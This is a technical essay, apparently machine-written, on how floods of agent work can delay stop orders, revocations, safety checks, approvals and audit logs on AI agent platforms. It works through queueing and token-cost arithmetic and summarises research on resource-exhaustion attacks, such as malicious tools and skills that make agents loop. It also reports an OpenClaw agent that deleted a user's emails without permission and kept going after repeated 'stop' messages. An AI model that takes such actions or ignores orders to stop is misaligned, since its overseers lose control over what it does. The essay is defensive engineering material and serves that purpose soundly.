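# Keeping cancellation and security functions available when AI agent platforms are flooded

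## How a flood of agent work can disable the means of stopping it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with some tool (a database query, an email, a shell command), and the model reads the result and chooses again. An agent platform is a collection of services that runs agents for many people at once. It can do only so much work at a time, and a flood is demand above that limit, whether from an attack, a fault or ordinary heavy use.

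In most systems, a flood of work slows the service and runs up a bill. Agents make a flood worse because they keep sending messages, changing records and starting other agents while it lasts, so somebody has to be able to stop them. If the order to stop travels over the same queues and connections as the agents' work, the flood delays that order too.

### One request through the platform

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department types, "Find out why we paid this supplier twice, and draft a refund request." An application passes the text to the platform, which checks who the clerk is and puts the job in a queue, where it waits until a worker program is free. The worker then takes the job and begins the agent loop.

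*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the list of available tools and the clerk's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the payment ledger. If it requests a search, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then, so one sentence from the clerk may lead to hundreds of model calls. The prompt also grows at every step, because each call includes the conversation so far. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, but only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

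These calls pass through a gateway, a service outside the agent that can inspect, delay or refuse them. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is drafting a reference design for platforms with several agents. The draft has three gateways, one each for routing incoming requests to agents, calls to models, and calls to tools over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools). The model gateway handles authentication, input checks, output filtering, rate limits and cost management. This puts much of the platform's protection in the path of its ordinary traffic. Behind the gateway, the model service has a fixed number of slots, each of which can handle one call at a time. When every slot is busy, a new call has to wait or is refused.

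The clerk's agent may also split the job, starting one sub-agent to read the correspondence with the supplier and another to go through the ledger. Each sub-agent runs its own loop and may start more sub-agents. All the work that follows from the clerk's one sentence, including the sub-agents' work, is a single run. Starting several agents, tool calls or messages at once is called fan-out.

### The protective functions and three kinds of harm

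Five protective functions keep a run under control. Cancellation is an order to stop work that the platform has already accepted. Revocation withdraws a permission or credential, such as the agent's access to the ledger, before it expires. Safety checks, often run by a second language model, pass or block a prompt, an answer or a proposed action. Approvals hold an action, here sending the refund request, until a person agrees to it. Audit logging records what the agent did and on whose authority. Each of these functions relies on other parts of the system. A stop order has to reach the worker that runs the agent, an approval request has to reach a person and the answer has to come back, and a safety check that uses a model needs a slot like any other model call.

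A flood can raise a platform's bill, because most platforms pay for model calls by use. It can also disrupt service, so that the clerk's colleagues wait or get errors. And it can leave operators unable to stop agents, so that someone presses the stop button and the emails keep going out. These three harms often occur together, but they can easily occur separately, and a remedy for one can cause another. A platform that adds servers as demand rises keeps its service up but spends more. A hard spending cap limits the bill, but if safety checks draw on the same account, the cap cuts them off too. A platform with a fixed-price contract can lose the ability to stop its agents while its bill stays the same.

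Security catalogues have names for the first two harms. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses the term "unbounded consumption" when an application allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of the model to produce output). Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists denial of service, economic loss, theft of the model and degraded service as consequences. It also defines denial of wallet, in which an attacker starts a high volume of operations on a service that charges per use, until the provider can no longer sustain the cost. Agents can cause the same problem without an attacker, and FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls* lists poorly throttled agent loops among the causes and exhausted token budgets and throttling among the effects (tokens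 are the word fragments that models read and write, and the units in which usage is billed).

In the current edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, issued in August, OWASP (2026) ranks Unbounded Consumption sixth, up from tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the new text, says the entry's emphasis has shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to make the victim compute a great deal. According to Invicti, the entry now also calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers on individual agents, which cut an agent off when its consumption becomes abnormal. The rise in rank is weaker evidence than it appears, because a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries the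 rest.

OWASP's 2025 definition and FINOS's both omit the third harm, which is losing the ability to stop agent work. An engineer who follows either catalogue could cap spending and keep the service responsive on average without ever checking how long a stop request takes during a flood.

### A platform with a hundred slots

A small hypothetical platform has 100 slots for model calls, and each call takes 5 seconds, so it can serve 100 ÷ 5 = 20 calls a second. Ordinary demand, including safety checks, is 14 calls a second. That keeps 14 × 5 = 70 slots busy on average and leaves 30 idle, so calls wait very little.

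Now a flood adds 10 calls a second. Demand is 24, capacity is still 20, and the backlog grows by 4 calls every second. After five minutes 1,200 calls are waiting. The platform takes them in order of arrival, 20 a second, so whatever joins the end of the queue at that moment waits 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 seconds. If the newcomer is a stop request, it waits 60 seconds. In general:

wait = (demand − capacity) ÷ capacity × time since the flood began

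With these numbers, each second of flooding adds a fifth of a second to the wait, so after an hour the wait is twelve minutes. The flood in this example is smaller than the ordinary traffic and pushes demand only 20% past capacity.

During the minute that the stop request waits, the platform starts another 1,200 calls. About 500 of them, or 10 in every 24, belong to the flood. If each of those 500 leads to an email or a change to a record, about 500 unwanted actions occur after the operator presses the button.

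Safety checks fail sooner. Suppose the platform allows a check ten seconds to answer, and the check is itself a 5-second model call. The check can then wait at most 5 seconds in the queue, and the wait reaches 5 seconds when the flood is 25 seconds old. From then on every check misses its deadline, and the platform has to either let actions through unchecked or refuse them all. Ordinary users' work also slows down. A task of twenty model calls in a row goes from 100 seconds to over twenty minutes once each call waits a minute for its slot.

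The problem also continues after the flood ends. If the flood lasts five minutes, it leaves a backlog of 1,200 calls. The platform can then spare 6 calls a second for the backlog, so clearing it takes another 200 seconds.

These figures are averages, and real queues are worse because calls vary in length and arrive in bunches. Lines form even when there is spare capacity on average. One of the questions in Harchol-Balter and Scully's *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners* is why delays are so high when utilisation is so low. The figures also assume that all requests share one queue. A platform that reserves a few slots for stop requests and safety checks avoids most of the problem.

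### Agents that wait for their answers

A simple agent limits its own load on the platform because it waits for the answer to each call before sending the next. It never has more than one call outstanding, and it sends calls more slowly when the platform slows down.

The effect is large. On an idle platform, where each call takes 5 seconds, fifty faulty agents that call the model again as soon as they get an answer would together make 10 calls a second, the same rate as the flood in the example. They can't keep up that rate once the slots are full. Ordinary requests still arrive at 14 a second, which leaves 6 a second for the fifty agents, so each agent gets an answer every 50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3 seconds, of which 5 are the call itself and 3.3 are waiting. The backlog settles at about 67 calls. Holding the wait at a full minute would take 390 such agents.

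*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) calls a load closed when a new job arrives only because an earlier one has finished, and open when jobs arrive regardless. It adds that system designers generally pay little attention to which kind they simulate. In *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse* (2023), Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who now works on agents, ranks the distinction among the most important concepts in systems performance. A backlog can grow without limit under an open load, but not under a closed load of fixed size. Agent platforms can turn a closed load into an open one in several ways.

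The most obvious source of additional load is new triggers. A schedule, an incoming email or a message from another system can start a run, even when many earlier runs are unfinished. A single agent can also make calls in parallel, so one that requests summaries of ten documents at once has ten calls outstanding. Fan-out to sub-agents adds more calls, because each sub-agent runs its own loop and waits only for its own answers. If sub-agents can start further sub-agents, the total has no obvious ceiling.

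Abandoned calls are harder to see. If an agent gives up on a call after 30 seconds and sends it again, the first call stays in the queue unless something withdraws it. It eventually reaches a slot and occupies it for 5 seconds, producing an answer that nobody will read. With a 60-second queue, the agent can have three copies of the same call on the platform while counting only one. A limit of one call at a time therefore protects the platform only if the platform, rather than the agent, counts the calls.

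### Where the flood comes from

A malicious outsider can overload a platform by sending too many requests. Requests sent with a stolen credential look like a customer's. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that attackers will run large workloads this way and leave the bill to the credential's owner. An outsider can also overload a platform without sending extra requests. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make a model generate far more output than the task needs, so each call holds a slot for longer. If the average call on the example platform took 10 seconds instead of 5, capacity would halve to 10 calls a second, which is below ordinary demand.

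A malicious tool or skill (a skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) works from inside a run that an honest user started. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes planted text that tells the agent to summarise a passage a thousand times or to keep delegating tasks to itself. Checks on who is making the request don't help, because the user is who they claim to be. Researchers have found that such tools can multiply a run's consumption many times over.

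Faulty agents can flood a platform without any attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can go on calling models or tools with no effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, under 1% of the sample. One is an ordinary agent loop with neither a cap on calls nor a timeout, in which the program calls the model again for as long as the model asks for another tool, and adds to the prompt each time. The common frameworks offer caps, but developers leave them out, set them to useless values or attach them to the wrong part of the program. The method finds only loops that are visible in code, so it misses agents that repeat themselves because of their own behaviour, and it doesn't measure how often any of these loops has run away in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) provides evidence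 closer to practice, from agents that had access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. They fell into conversational loops that consumed resources, and in response to harmless requests they readily started background processes with no condition for ending.

Legitimate heavy use can also cause a flood, for example when every clerk in a department starts a run on the same afternoon at the end of the month. Forcepoint estimates in the same TechRadar report that one apparently simple request can lead to tens or hundreds of downstream operations. Forcepoint sells security products and so has an interest in raising alarm, but Bolin's remark about hundreds of tool calls is consistent with its estimate.

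The lasting remedy depends on the cause and may be to block the account, remove the tool, repair the code or buy more capacity. In the first minutes, however, each cause can produce the same growing queue, so the operator has to be able to stop runs before anyone knows which remedy applies.

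## Listing what each protective function depends on

An operator can stop a run during a flood only if everything the stop order needs on its way to the agent still works. Architecture diagrams tend to show what each component is for but not what the components share. Tracing one real request at a time, from the person or program that starts it to the point where it takes effect, is a more reliable way to find these dependencies.

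The engineer starts a test run, then issues a stop request, a revocation, a safety check, an approval and an audit record. At each step, the engineer notes what the request waits for (a queue, a free worker, a database lock), which other service has to respond first, and what the request uses up, such as model quota, money or somebody's time. The engineer lists any of these that ordinary agent work also uses. Each request has to be followed until it takes effect. For a stop request, that means following the run to its last tool call, which may come well after the dashboard displays "stopped".

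The trace must also cover whatever each service itself depends on. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, by Hartman and Desai, describes a failure of this kind at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. The storage beneath one service, Workers KV, failed and disrupted many others, including parts of the customer dashboard, for nearly two and a half hours.

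Status pages are a poor substitute for tracing what each function depends on. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a control system for agents that their company, Aurite AI, built. One component was supposed to verify the audit records, but for fifty days it verified nothing while reporting that it was ready. Because it was disconnected, it produced no errors, and it treated the absence of errors as a sign of health.

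### Five traces

To stop a run, an operator typically logs in to the dashboard, finds the run and presses stop. The dashboard calls the platform's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, and the API checks with an authorisation service that this person may stop this run. The API then writes the stop command to a database and sends it to the worker that runs the agent. The worker reads the command when it next checks for one, perhaps after the current tool call ends. The command must also reach any sub-agents on other workers. Agents' own calls go through the same authorisation service, database and workers, so they use almost all of this path.

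Some stop buttons rely on the developer's application to stop the work. In the chat service Slack, the button on an agent session only sends that application a notice, as Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* explains. If the application is busy with other notices, the stop request waits too. A platform can't safely save time by skipping the authorisation check. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that let unauthorised people trigger its stop phrases.

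A revocation starts in much the same way, but it takes effect where the system checks the agent's permission. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, agents ask a central service before every action, and the service looks up a kill switch each time, so a revoked agent fails at its next action. A flood of actions therefore also floods that service with lookups, probably on the same database tables where the operator's revocation must be written. A platform that checks permissions only when a run starts avoids that load, but a revocation then does nothing to runs already in progress. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, argue that revocations in the middle of a task must interrupt the agents.

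Safety checks made by a model depend on the model provider's limit on how many calls the platform's API key or account may make. Suppose the limit is 1,200 calls a minute, the same as the example platform's capacity. Ordinary demand is 840 calls a minute, of which 240 are safety checks, and a flood adds 600. The provider now refuses 240 of the 1,440 calls, or one in six. If the refusals fall at random, 40 safety checks fail every minute, and a task with twenty checked actions has only about a one-in-forty chance of finishing without a failed check. A second key helps only if the provider counts its calls separately. This argument is based on how quotas work, not on a recorded outage. A check that runs inside the agent's own program depends on that program instead, so anything that crashes or stalls the agent does the same to the check.

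An approval depends on a database to store the agent's proposed refund, email or chat to send a notification, and a person to read it, log in and decide. Some platforms keep a worker occupied until the person decides, so fifty undecided refunds make fifty workers unavailable. Reviewers' time is also limited. During its flood, the example platform completes about 500 of the flood's calls a minute. If one in a hundred proposes something that needs approval, five requests arrive each minute, and at two minutes per request, ten reviewers are needed to keep up.

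Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under such pressure start approving by reflex, and that this can go unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through. They recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per decision, and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. The planted errors matter most because a reviewer who has stopped reading looks very productive by the other measures.

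An audit record needs a database connection, storage and sometimes a signature. Oswal and Cadeddu link each record to the one before it so that later tampering is detectable. If the platform signs each record before it lets the action proceed, each action has to wait until the earlier records in the chain are signed. With a signature that takes 50 milliseconds, a single chain can take at most 20 actions a second, however many workers the platform adds. Signing later removes the wait but leaves recent records unprotected until they are signed, which is why Oswal and Cadeddu call the choice a security decision. They also note that agents tend to retry refused actions, so a log with one row per refusal would fill up fastest when something is wrong. They instead keep one row for each type of action in each organisation. Their evidence is design experience from a few private pilots, with no measured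 results.

The table lists what each protective function depends on in a typical platform. An engineer would replace the general entries with the names of their own platform's services, keys and queues.

| Function | What it needs | What can exhaust it | How the failure shows to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: giving the order | Dashboard, login service, API authorisation | Agents' own API calls; dashboard pages that reload or retry | The page won't load, login fails, or the button returns an error |
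| Cancellation: delivering the order | A queue or network connection to the worker; a worker free to read it | A backlog of agent jobs; long tool calls; too many open connections | The run shows "stopping" while new actions keep appearing |
| Cancellation: typing "stop" to the agent | The agent's next model call, and so a model slot | A running tool; a full model queue | The message shows as delivered and the agent carries on |
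| Revocation | Identity service, a database write, a fresh check at each action | Permission lookups by agents; locks on the same tables | The console shows the permission as withdrawn, yet calls that use it succeed |
| Safety check | Model slot, provider quota, spending account | Agent calls on the same key; a spending cap | Timeouts and quota errors, or a sudden drop in blocked actions if unchecked ones go through |
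| Approval | Notification channel, login service, a person's attention, sometimes a worker | Requests from many runs at once | Old requests pile up, or approvals speed up while time per decision falls |
| Audit record | Database connection, storage, signing service | Retry loops; actions queuing for one chain | Every action slows down, or the log holds fewer actions than the tools performed |

### Stop instructions typed into the conversation

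Many agents take instructions by chat, so a user who wants one to stop will naturally type "stop". If the program around the agent recognises this as a command, it can end the run directly. Otherwise, the model receives it as an ordinary message at its next call at the earliest. The model may then misinterpret the request or not follow it.

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked it to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW"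 at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

She blamed compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation to fit the model's input. Her inbox was large enough to trigger it, and her original instruction got lost. That may explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but it doesn't by itself explain why three new orders to stop had no effect.

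OpenClaw's documentation suggests a reason, though it can't settle what happened on Yue's machine. The program ends a run when a message consists only of a phrase on a fixed list. Version 2026.2.24, released shortly after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes. All three of her orders are on the current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. A copy of the older documentation in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, indicates that the program by default held messages not on the list until the current run had ended. Under that setting, an unrecognised "STOP OPENCLAW" would have waited until the run it was supposed to stop had ended.

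The default has since changed. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the program now inserts an ordinary message into the active run where it can. Tools already running still finish first, and the model sees the message before its next decision. In the settings that still hold messages back, the program keeps at most 20 per session by default and replaces the oldest with summaries, so a stop order in unusual words could reach the agent as part of a summary. The separate stop command bypasses the conversation and aborts the session's queued and active work. Ending a background process that the agent started still depends on the agent, since OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill it.

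Other products make the same distinction. Replit, which sells a coding agent, has a queue for messages that wait until the agent finishes its current turn, and a separate Stop control that interrupts the turn. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reported that the tool blocked a stop request typed while a command was running, because it hadn't yet processed the previous message. The Antigravity report comes from a single user, and Yue's case involved one agent on one computer rather than a flooded platform, where a typed stop would take even longer.

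### Cloudflare's outage of 12 September 2025

The clearest documented case of a request loop disabling an authorisation service happened at Cloudflare and involved no agents. The company described it in a post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's customers change their settings through a web dashboard that calls the company's APIs. One of these APIs belongs to the Tenant Service, which the other APIs need to decide whether a request is authorised.

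At 16:32 UTC Cloudflare released a new version of its dashboard with a bug. The dashboard uses React, a library for building web pages, which can rerun a piece of code whenever any item on a given list changes. The list included an object that the page recreated at every update. React treated each new object as a change and reran the code, so displaying the page once triggered many calls to the Tenant Service instead of one. The page also retried failed calls.

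The service kept working for over an hour. At 17:50 Cloudflare began deploying a new version of the Tenant Service, and by 17:57 the load had overwhelmed it. Other APIs then returned errors because they couldn't check whether requests were authorised.

Engineers gave the Tenant Service more resources, and by 18:17 the APIs were back to 98% availability, but the dashboard didn't recover. The service was still reporting many errors, and the team suspected these were keeping the dashboard down. At 18:58 they released a patch that removed some of the failing code, but it caused a second API outage. They imposed a temporary limit on requests to the service at 19:01 and reversed the patch at 19:12, which restored the dashboard to full availability 75 minutes after the outage began.

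Engineers saw the rise in traffic at once but couldn't tell retries from new requests. Cloudflare believes they would have found the loop more easily if they had known that most requests were new. It has since begun marking each dashboard request as new or a retry. It also fixed the dashboard, gave the Tenant Service substantially more capacity, added earlier warnings, and brought forward a move to a release system that automatically reverses faulty updates. When the service restarted, every open dashboard logged in again and caused another surge, so Cloudflare planned to add random delays between retries.

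A web page stuck in a loop puts the same kind of load on a service as an agent that keeps retrying failed calls. More importantly for an agent platform, a loop that overloads the authorisation service can block an operator's request to stop the loop, because that request needs authorisation. Adding capacity only partly helped Cloudflare because the extra requests kept coming.

Cloudflare keeps the systems that customers use to change settings separate from the network that carries website traffic, so traffic continued normally during the outage. On an agent platform, the same separation could leave agents working while nobody can reach the controls. Agents that require fresh authorisation for each action would stall along with the dashboard, while those holding credentials that remain valid would keep going.

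Cloudflare later did something close to the inventory described here, after two larger outages that November and December. Cloudflare reported that during the November outage the dashboard mostly worked, but most users couldn't log in because the login page needed Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that customers who were already logged in, or who held API tokens, could still get access. Cloudflare's security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The company then audited the tools its engineers need in an emergency and, as it reported the following year, built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which covered few tools. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using the new routes.

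## Working out how far one request can multiply

After tracing which queues and quotas a stop order shares with agent work, an engineer needs to estimate how much of that work a single request can create. The estimate depends on how many times each agent can call the model, how much text it sends each time, and how many agents can join the run. The arithmetic is simple, but on some platforms one of these numbers has no limit.

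### One agent in a loop

A short formula gives the total input of an agent whose prompt grows at every turn. Let s be the starting context, meaning the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let d be the growth per turn, which is the model's last reply plus whatever the tool returned. The first turn sends s tokens, the second s + d, the third s + 2d, and turn n sends s + (n − 1)d. Added together:

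total input tokens = n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2

With s = 10,000 and d = 2,000, ten turns send 190,000 tokens and fifty turns send 2.95 million. Multiplying the ten-turn total by five would give only 950,000 tokens, about a third of the true figure, because the second term grows with the square of the number of turns.

Both s and d should come from the platform's own logs, because both can differ from what the operator expects. Dong and Lu (2026) note in *Clawdrain* that OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into the prompt at every call, even if the agent doesn't use the skill. An unused skill with 1,000 tokens of instructions therefore adds 50,000 tokens to a fifty-turn run. Growth is also uneven. If a tool returns a 50,000-token document at turn five of fifty, the agent resends it in each of the 45 later calls, which adds 2.25 million tokens and nearly doubles the total for the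 run.

The model's context window, the most text it can take in one call, limits the input for each turn. The example agent fills a 200,000-token window at turn 96. If the program can't shorten the conversation, the run ends there with an error. Compaction, which shortens the conversation, removes this unplanned limit and lets the agent continue indefinitely. A safe estimate of the input for a long run is then the number of turns times the full window. Output is at most the number of turns times the most tokens the model may write in one reply.

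### What prompt caching changes

With prompt caching, a model service can charge less for text it has already processed. In the best case, the service processes each token as new only once, so the number of new tokens over n turns is s + (n − 1)d, which grows linearly with n. The number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of n.

The table assumes, for illustration, that a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one. The last column ignores caching and multiplies the input by 73 agents, a number explained below.

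| Turns | Input tokens, one agent | Of which new | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens | Input tokens, 73 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | 44,200 | 13.9 million |
| 50 | 2,950,000 | 108,000 | 392,200 | 215 million |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | 208,000 | 1,277,200 | 796 million |

Caching cuts the cost of the fifty-turn run to about an eighth. Even with caching, going from ten turns to fifty multiplies the cost by almost nine.

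Caching may also save less during a flood, because a service may discard saved computation when memory runs short or too much time passes between turns, and a flood makes both more likely. The engineer also has to find out whether the provider's quota counts repeated tokens in full. If it does, a run can be cheap and still use up the quota that safety checks need. The full input figure is therefore safer for capacity planning, while the cached figure is more useful for predicting an ordinary month's bill.

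### Agents that start other agents

If each agent may start b sub-agents, and there are h layers of sub-agents below the first agent, the largest possible tree has

1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1) ÷ (b − 1) agents

for any b above 1. With b = 8 and h = 2, that makes 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 agents. Most runs will presumably stay far below this ceiling, but one that reaches it can disturb a whole platform.

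On the example platform with 100 slots, ordinary work leaves room for 6 more calls a second. If the 64 agents in the lowest layer are working while the others wait for them, each of the 64 gets an answer every 64 ÷ 6 ≈ 10.7 seconds once the queue settles. It spends 5.7 of those seconds waiting in the queue, longer than the 5 seconds a safety check can wait. If each of the 64 agents takes fifty turns, they need 3,200 calls in total, which take about nine minutes. One user's request therefore makes safety checks miss their deadline for most of that time. With a third layer, the tree has 585 agents, 512 of them in the lowest layer, and the wait approaches 80 seconds.

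A limit of "at most eight sub-agents" may mean eight in total or eight at a time. If it means eight at a time, an agent that takes ten turns can start eight new ones at each turn, or 80 in all. With two layers, the ceiling is then 1 + 80 + 6,400 = 6,481 agents instead of 73. If one agent may delegate to a second, and the second may delegate back to the first, the depth h has no limit unless the platform counts the layers itself. Retries multiply all these figures again.

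### Whether anything limits the number of turns

The turn limit in the agent's settings may not be the right value for n in the formulas. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes attach this limit to the wrong part of the program. For example, if an agent may take ten turns and a second program evaluates its answer, restarting it whenever the answer is unsatisfactory, the limit applies separately to each attempt and the agent can be restarted any number of times.

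To find such gaps, their detector, IAL-Scan, translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, retries and limits, because the eight frameworks it supports express these differently. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, and searches it for cycles that an agent can enter and that contain either an expensive call or data that grows with each pass. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, so "repeat until the model stops asking for tools" fails the check.

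Of the 68 loops the researchers confirmed, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were tool-call loops and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. One loop came from an NVIDIA sample project for a virtual assistant. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt made the prompt longer. A reviewer could easily take this ordinary defensive code for an improvement in reliability.

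The detector's first stage, code analysis, is more dependable than its second, in which a language model filters the results. The code analysis flagged the same 340 possible loops in 264 projects each time it ran. The language model discarded most of them, leaving 74 for human review, but in two repeat runs it kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 real loops. A team checking its own project could skip the language model and review every candidate by hand, since the code analysis flagged an average of only about 1.3 per project.

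The number of loops IAL-Scan misses is harder to establish. Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to Codex, which found 50 of the 68 loops, and to a language model that read the files one by one, which found 23. Together they found seven real loops that IAL-Scan had missed. But the comparison covered only projects in which IAL-Scan had flagged something, so it doesn't measure what IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285.

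### Tools that prolong a run

A malicious tool can push a run towards its ceiling while still doing what the user asked. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Max Tokens*, 2026) built such tools by changing only the text that a tool server shows to the agent. The altered server replies that the procedure isn't finished and requests another call with a long input, which the model has to write out. After several rounds, the server returns the correct result.

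The researchers tried this on six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 3 32B, with 464 requests from two standard collections of tool-use tasks. The paper measures cost in output tokens. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on one of the collections, where the average rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per request. The smallest increase was about 65-fold.

The multiple depends mostly on how short the normal answer was, so it is a weaker measure of the danger than it seems. Under attack, all six models averaged between roughly 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. Replies were limited to 16,384 tokens each, and the experiments used about six tool calls per request, so the ceiling for the tool-calling steps was about 6 × 16,384 = 98,304 tokens. The highest average reached 92% of that ceiling, so an engineer could have estimated the damage from the reply limit and the number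 of tool calls, without knowing anything about the attack.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on other users' work. A model server stores intermediate results for each conversation in a part of graphics-processor memory called the key-value cache, and it can't take on more work once the cache is full. Peak use of this cache was typically below 1% in normal runs and between 35% and 74% under attack. A harmless job running alongside an attack lost about half its speed on average, ranging from 35% to 66% depending on the model and task collection. If the example platform lost half its capacity, it couldn't keep up with ordinary demand.

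These experiments ran in a simulator, with prepared tool replies and tasks that needed only one tool. Dong and Lu tested a similar attack in a working installation of OpenClaw, using the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They installed a malicious skill that requires several rounds of "verification" before it returns a harmless result, and ran it at three strengths. Median cumulative input rose to between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of a normal request.

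| Model | Normal request, input tokens | Under attack, input tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.30 to 16.40 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.74 to 2.87 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.79 to 5.12 times |

The gap between 16 and 658 has several causes. The first figure counts input and the second counts output. OpenClaw also starts from a much longer prompt, which makes any multiple smaller. Its agents had a command line, so the models could write short scripts to produce the long text that the skill required. Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in its most expensive configuration. Almost all of the cost came from resending the growing conversation, which the squared term in the formula represents. Better models may therefore avoid writing pages of pointless text but still be expensive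 to run.

*Clawdrain* uses the median normal request as its baseline rather than the same task without the malicious skill, so the comparison is less precise than its decimals suggest. Dong and Lu also compared one Gemini run with a matched normal run and found that it used 8.89 times as many tokens, about half the headline figure.

The data also gives a rough check on how caching affects cost. For Claude at the strongest setting, repeated tokens rose almost sixfold and new tokens by about two-thirds. If repeated tokens were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the fivefold increase in input would become roughly a threefold increase in cost. For Gemini, caching would not change the multiple, because new and repeated tokens rose in the same proportion. Some of these figures may be estimates, though. The repeated share is 90.6% in three of the six measurements, across two companies' models,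 which would be an odd coincidence.

Limiting the number of requests does little against these attacks, since each begins with one ordinary request. The presentation of *ThinkTrap* (2026), which attacks the model service directly, reports that a single prompt can trigger unbounded generation and that the attack still works under strict rate limits. Filtering out strange-looking text doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Li and colleagues found in *NaturalSloth* that plain instructions to do something impractical and meaningless can be enough to make a model generate far too much.

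### Memory and disk space

Agents' use of memory and disk space on the machines that run them accumulates, as their token use does. Luo, Dai and colleagues studied this in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper. They tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 ways to make 16 of them stop responding. Fifteen of the flaws had entries in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities when the paper appeared.

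The tool AgentDoS first analyses an agent's code to find where the agent stores data and how long the data stays there. A language model then writes requests that should lead the agent to those places, and rewrites them according to how much memory or disk each attempt consumed. AgentDoS reports a flaw only when the agent becomes unresponsive, so it produced no false alarms. However, the test machines were small, and a larger server would take longer to become unresponsive. Each agent got the minimum hardware it requires or, where its developers state no minimum, 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk.

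The worst case for storage depends on how long an agent keeps its data. For data deleted at the end of a turn, the worst case is the largest single request. Data that lasts for a session adds up over all the session's turns, and data that the agent never deletes adds up over every session since installation. One of the agents limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 MB, and each session to about ten exchanges. Both limits worked, but the agent never deleted the files. At 300 MB each, 34 downloads fill a 10 GB disk, and an attacker can make that many in four consecutive sessions.

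A model's context window doesn't limit stored data that is never sent to the model. Another agent kept every exchange in memory but by default left that history out of the prompt. The conversation therefore never reached the model's limit, and the stored history could grow until memory ran out.

In the five best-known agents, 62% of the places that stored data permanently did so for the developers' purposes, such as recording what each run had done. If the audit log shares a disk with this data, a flood can fill the disk and stop the log when investigators most need it. Luo and colleagues also describe how an attacker can nearly fill the disk and leave, so that the next ordinary user triggers the failure and appears in the records to have caused it.

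Developers have begun to fix these flaws with limits at more than one level. AutoGPT now limits each downloaded file to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and it deletes the directory when the task ends. With only the per-file limit, the total size of the downloaded files would have remained unlimited.

### Two runaway agents

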